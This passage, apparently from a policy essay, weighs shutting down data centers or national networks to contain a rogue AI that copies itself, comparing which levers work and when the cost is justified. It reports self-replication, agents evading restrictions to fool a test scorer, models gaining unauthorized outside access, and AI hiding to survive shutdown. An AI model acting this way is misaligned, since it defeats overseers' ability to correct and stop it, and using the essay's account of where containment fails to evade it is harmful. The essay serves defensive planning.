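Taken one after another, these steps would take about 36 days. Officials who acted without identifying the attacker would need about 11 days. If they also noticed the problem at once and already had the authority, they would need a little over three hours. Palisade's model copied itself to three more servers in less time than that, so even the fastest response might be too slow to catch every copy of an AI that kept finding suitable machines. The steps can overlap, and the precedents come from very different emergencies, so the totals are only a guide to which steps take the most time.

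The grounding of aircraft on September 11, 2001 is the most encouraging precedent. Ben Sliney, the manager who gave the order, was on his first day in the job, and he acted without waiting for the president's approval or for the hijackers to be identified. About 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and the sky was nearly clear of civilian flights two and a half hours later. But the pilots wanted to land, and the controllers could reach them by radio. A carrier's night manager ordered to disconnect a city would have to wonder whether the order was genuine, whether it was lawful and who would pay for the damage.

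A company can act sooner on its own systems. OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm and would then need a few minutes to stop the machines, so the whole response would take less than an hour. According to Axios, the company wants to make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic. The proposed Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report a breach after becoming aware of it, which is far too long for DHS to rely on those reports in an emergency.

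Governments could save the most time by settling questions of authority beforehand. For example, they could give a named official the power to disconnect a particular building for a few hours and require a judge to review the order before anyone extended it, much as California does for its own agencies. Carriers would need a way to check that an order was genuine without using the networks it would shut down. This would be easier to justify for one data center than for a country, since a false alarm would cut off far fewer people.

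## Which levers would contain which kinds of rogue AI

A government with the authority to order a shutdown would still have to choose what to shut down. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would halt the incident, find out who controls that measure, and decide how to check that it has worked. The choice depends mostly on where the AI is running: only in known data centers (case A), partly on rented or hijacked machines (case B), or worldwide in self-sufficient copies (case C).

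| Lever | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off or unplug a data center | Stops every copy | Stops the copies inside | Stops a few copies |
| Disconnect single machines | Rarely needed | Stops the copies that people find | Too many to find in time |
| Cut off all users in a country | Unnecessary | Slows copying, but also slows the search | Stops most remote action there, while copies keep running |
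| Close a country's border | Unnecessary | Useful if every copy is on one side | Separates groups of copies |
| Withdraw backbone routes | Unnecessary | Slows long-distance copying | Short messages probably continue |
| Switch off the DNS root | Unnecessary | Little effect if the AI has saved addresses | Little effect if the AI has saved addresses |
| Disable sea cables and large exchanges | Unnecessary | Slows copying between continents | Copies on the same continent stay connected |
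| Freeze accounts and stablecoins, or block payments to hosting companies | Little effect | Slows renting, but not hijacking | Little effect |
| Remove banks from SWIFT | No direct effect | Little effect | May put slow pressure on a government that refuses to act |
| Halt trading | Only if the AI is trading | Only if the AI is trading | Only if the AI is trading |
| Close banks or settlement | Little effect | Slows renting at great cost | Little effect |

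### Known data centers

In case A, operators can stop every copy by switching off the buildings. Unplugging the buildings' network connections would also protect outsiders, and would leave the AI running for investigators to study. A national internet shutdown would add almost nothing, because an AI that has lost its own connections can't attack a hospital even if the hospital stays online.

The narrow measure remains better even if officials know only that the AI is in one of five data centers. Shutting down all five would disrupt many businesses, but most phones, shops and emergency lines elsewhere would keep working.

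The bigger danger in case A is that nobody acts in time. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, argues that people hesitate because customers and shareholders would certainly lose money from a shutdown, while the benefit is a disaster that never happens. The essay compares this to NASA's decision to leave the Artemis I rocket on its launch pad as a storm approached in 2022. Moving the rocket would have delayed the launch, and by the time the forecast clearly showed a hurricane, it was too late to move it. A similar delay at a data center could turn case A into case B.

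### Rented and hijacked machines

In case B, a network cut can give defenders more time, but how much that helps depends on how the cut affects their search for the AI. Suppose there are 100 copies, each copy makes one more every day, and defenders then remove half of the total. The number rises to 200 and falls back to 100 each day, so the defenders make no progress. If a network cut stops the copying and the defenders still remove half of the copies each day, fewer than one copy remains on average after seven days.

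But the defenders also use the network. If the cut slows them to removing only a tenth of the remaining copies each day, reaching the same point takes 44 days. The AI still loses, but the country is offline for six weeks instead of one.

Officials might get much of the benefit of a shutdown from narrower limits. Companies that rent out GPU servers could cap how fast their customers send data. At 1 megabit per second, a 119-gigabyte model would take 11 days to leave a server, while many ordinary services could continue. For a few days, sites such as Hugging Face could also stop distributing the model the AI runs on, in case new copies are downloading it. These limits would not stop a copy on a hijacked machine from spreading to other machines in the same office.

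Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks on services a rogue AI might use to gain resources, including cloud computing, online finance and websites where it could hire freelancers. They also suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with one. An AI with a stolen identity or a human helper could still pass a check, but it would need a new identity or helper each time a company caught it. Together with frozen accounts, these checks could make renting servers slow and unreliable, but they would not affect an AI's use of hijacked machines.

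Cutting a country's internet connections to the rest of the world would work best very early. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", when a capable AI has just become independent but still relies on a few machines that people can identify. If all of those machines are in one country, cutting those connections could keep the AI there while investigators search. But the window may last only hours, and even Iran's prepared system took more than two hours to stop nearly all traffic.

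### Copies around the world

In case C, copies on hijacked computers can wait out a national shutdown with almost no harm to themselves, while the shutdown could cost the United States tens of billions of dollars a day. If the copies stopped doing anything noticeable, officials would face growing pressure to reconnect the country, with no good way to tell whether the AI was gone.

Copies can also act locally, so one inside a water company's network could still interfere with the pumps after the company lost its internet connection. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that an agent that escapes without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once, but combining network measures would not solve either problem.

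Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers. They suggest further research on cutting off parts of the power grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses and using cyber weapons on a massive scale.

A brief network cut could still help in case C if officials learned that the copies were about to attack together and needed to exchange information first. It would help much less if the copies had already agreed on the targets and the date.

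### Accidents and adversaries

Cases A, B and C describe how far an AI has spread. Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework adds how capable the AI is and whether it is resisting control. The framework covers incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. No response plan can help if regaining control is impossible, so Gruetzemacher recommends making such incidents less likely, for example by designing robots that stop working unless people regularly authorize them.

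A loss of control can be accidental, with no adversary. For instance, many companies' AI purchasing agents might compete for electricity or credit so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can step in. Separating the agents ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers. In an adversarial loss of control, the AI adapts to whatever people do. Officials should respond with increasingly severe steps, each approved at a higher level than the last.

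Gruetzemacher divides both kinds of response into three classes:

| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one facility | Automatic cutoffs, sandboxes, points where a person must approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, counter-AI software |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency orders to shut down AI systems, dividing the national network into segments | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power |
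| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting cross-border links | Shutting down power and production |

Gruetzemacher expects a big jump between class 0 and class 1, because an AI that has left one data center has probably not stopped at two or three. The breach of Hugging Face suggests that intermediate cases can occur, since the agents had footholds at several companies and those companies dealt with them without a national order.

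The framework depends on telling accidents from adversaries, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection to later work. The July breach is hard to classify. The agents got around restrictions for days, but apparently mainly to fool a test's scorer. A circuit breaker that reset after 15 minutes would have let them continue. Operators could prevent this by keeping a system off after every automatic halt until someone has inspected it, which is affordable in one company's data center but very expensive on a national network.

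Gruetzemacher also wants a circuit breaker to leave the system disconnected if someone compromises the breaker. This is sensible for a single AI model, but on a national network it would let an attacker cause a blackout just by damaging the breaker. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for class 2 because a false alarm would have severe consequences, and the same concern applies to automatically shutting down a country's internet.

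### The restart problem

Suppose an AI had copies on 1,000 machines before a shutdown, and inspectors have a 99.9 percent chance of removing it from each one. On average, one copy will remain. If the number of copies doubles every day once the network is back, there will be more than 1,000 again after ten days, so weeks offline will have set the AI back by ten days of growth.

This is why Gruetzemacher wants officials to neutralize an AI before they restore service. A surviving AI might even be better off than before, because it could learn from its first attempt. But defenders would have learned too, and if they used the shutdown to revoke stolen passwords and repair the weaknesses the AI had exploited, a surviving copy might find too few new machines to replace the copies people removed. Making it harder for the AI to spread may be more realistic than finding every copy, although repairs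 take much longer without the internet.

People could also restart the AI by accident, for example by restoring a company's files from a backup made after the AI had broken in. In 2016 Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had taught it to post offensive messages. A week later, according to Second Thoughts, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay was mostly an embarrassment, and it ran on a system that Microsoft controlled.

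Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" for diagnostics before returning them to normal use. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the AI had already caused nearly existential damage.

Governments could also restore the internet at low speeds first. At 10 kilobits per second, people could send messages and shops could process many card payments, but copying a large model would take years. Surviving copies of the rogue AI could also exchange messages, so investigators would need to watch for them before governments allowed higher speeds.

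Special software might help find the remaining copies. In a RAND paper, Vermeer considers "digital vermin", programs that spread across computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue AI. He rates such tools as more likely to work than the other options he examines, but calls them highly speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. Vermeer suggests using them before an internet shutdown, while Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful after containment. After a shutdown, people might have to carry the software to each site on disks, because it can't spread over a network that is off.

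RAND's other last resort is to set off nuclear explosions in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Many buildings would weaken the pulse, the power grid could suffer catastrophic damage, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. He concludes that this may not be a viable option.

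### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A shutdown is worth ordering if, on average, it would prevent more harm than it causes:

q × r × D > C

Here q is the chance that the alarm is real, r is how much the shutdown lowers the probability of a catastrophe if the alarm is real, D is the damage the catastrophe would do, and C is the cost of the shutdown.

A week-long shutdown in the United States would cost $350 billion if each day caused $25 billion in lost output and deaths valued at about the same amount. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, and r the amount by which the shutdown would lower the probability of catastrophe if it is. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, about a third of a year's American output, the shutdown is worth its cost only if q × r exceeds 3.5 percent. Officials who are 50 percent sure that the alarm is real should therefore order the shutdown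 only if r is more than 7 percentage points. If they are only 10 percent sure, r must be more than 35 points. When q is below 3.5 percent, the shutdown isn't worth its cost even if it would be certain to prevent the catastrophe.

Delay and leakage both reduce r. Suppose officials are 30 percent sure that the alarm is real, and a real attack has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if nobody acts. The table adds three problems one at a time, each with an independent 50 percent chance of making the shutdown useless:

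| Problems included | r | q × r | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | $1.5 trillion |
| The order comes too late | 25% | 7.5% | $750 billion |
| Leakage also lets the AI continue | 12.5% | 3.75% | $375 billion |
| A surviving copy also resumes the attack | 6.25% | 1.9% | $188 billion |

With all three problems, the shutdown no longer justifies its $350 billion cost. The probabilities are only illustrations, but they show how a few ordinary weaknesses can undo the case for a measure that seems well worth its cost.

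Waiting for better evidence raises q but usually lowers r. On the first day, officials might be 10 percent sure, and a shutdown might lower the probability of catastrophe by 40 points. The product is 4 percent, which is just enough. A week later they might be 90 percent sure, but if the AI had spread so far that a shutdown would lower the probability by only 3 points, the product would be 2.7 percent, which is too low.

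The formula can mislead because it compares a shutdown with doing nothing, when officials often have a cheaper option. Suppose they are 50 percent sure that the alarm is real. Disconnecting several data centers would cost $1 billion and lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 points, while a national shutdown would cost $350 billion and lower it by 25. The national shutdown's expected benefit of $1.25 trillion far exceeds its cost. But the extra 5 points are worth only $250 billion and cost another $349 billion, so officials should disconnect the data centers instead.

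The cost is also unknown when the shutdown begins. A four-week shutdown at the same daily rate would cost $1.4 trillion and raise the threshold to 14 percent, and the daily cost would probably rise too.

Gruetzemacher proposes the simpler rule of beginning serious restrictions once the AI has done roughly as much damage as the restrictions would. Taken literally, this would mean waiting for about $350 billion of damage before ordering the week-long shutdown. But a shutdown can't undo past damage, and by then the AI might have spread too far to contain. Officials would do better to base the decision on the damage still to come, although this is harder to estimate.

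The formula is least useful when D includes human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $13 million, the figure US regulators use, extinction would cost about $100 quadrillion, and q × r would need to exceed only about one in 300,000. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They distinguish extinction from disasters humanity could recover from, and argue that evidence of serious disruption does not show that the further steps to extinction would follow.

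With so much at stake, it matters more whether a shutdown would lower the risk at all. If it harmed the defenders more than the AI, r would be negative, and a larger D would strengthen the case against a shutdown.

### Whether to prepare

Preparing for a shutdown costs much less than ordering one, and it can raise r if it lets a cut take effect in hours instead of days. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, were able to stop the agents in July 2026, and would have limited the damage by acting sooner. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that faster ways to shut down servers and data centers "may be a minor palliative" if AI becomes more capable very rapidly. That may be true of an AI that can outpace every human response.

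*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, uses this year's incidents to argue for a kill switch and calls them "warning shots". After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. A contractor had given those models internet access they should not have had. None of the incidents at either company involved models spreading beyond their developers' control, so they are good evidence for switches at AI companies but much weaker evidence for a national internet shutdown.

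Gruetzemacher also hopes that preparation would deter an AI from trying to take over, because it could not be sure of surviving the response. This works only if the AI cares about the outcome and believes that officials would order a shutdown. Preparation could also backfire, because an AI that expected a shutdown might hide better or copy itself earlier. Gruetzemacher notes that a system may take significant risks if it knows its developer will soon replace it. Deterrence may therefore be an added benefit of a shutdown system, but it is not a good reason to build one.

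Resilience is a better reason. If stocks of food and medicine, paper procedures in hospitals, and offline card payments halved the cost of the week-long shutdown, to $175 billion, q × r would need to exceed only 1.75 percent. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a disaster. Cheaper shutdowns might tempt officials to order them too readily, but the same preparations would also help during storms, cyberattacks and accidental outages.

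One of the main objections to a shutdown is that defenders would lose the network they use to share information and distribute patches. One-way satellite broadcasts might be a fairly safe way to deliver patches, because the receiving computers could not send anything back. The broadcaster would still have to make sure the AI had not altered the patches, and engineers would need to install the receivers before an emergency.

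Another objection is that an AI may need the network less than people do. This objection is strong in case C but weaker in case B, where the AI needs connections to rent machines, replace lost copies and attack distant targets. A brief network shutdown at that stage could hurt the AI more than the public, especially if emergency calls and domestic payments kept working.

False alarms are likely too. If officials had thought there was a 5 percent chance that rogue AI had caused the outages of November 2026, the week-long shutdown would have had to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 70 percentage points to be worthwhile. A hostile government could also fake signs of an escaped AI to make another country disconnect itself. The best protection is to require more evidence for broader measures. Disconnecting one data center for $1 billion would be worthwhile if q × r exceeded 0.01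 percent, so officials could disconnect it on weak evidence while they investigated.

Governments might also use the new powers against their own people. Iran's government defended its wartime blackout partly as protection against cyberattacks, and a government could similarly use a supposed AI emergency as an excuse to silence protesters. Time limits and review by judges would reduce this risk, but only in countries where governments obey the courts.

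What a government builds may matter more than the rules it writes. Filters in every carrier's network would give a future government a ready-made tool for censorship. The power to disconnect particular data centers would be much less useful for censorship and would work better against an AI in case A and many of the machines in case B.
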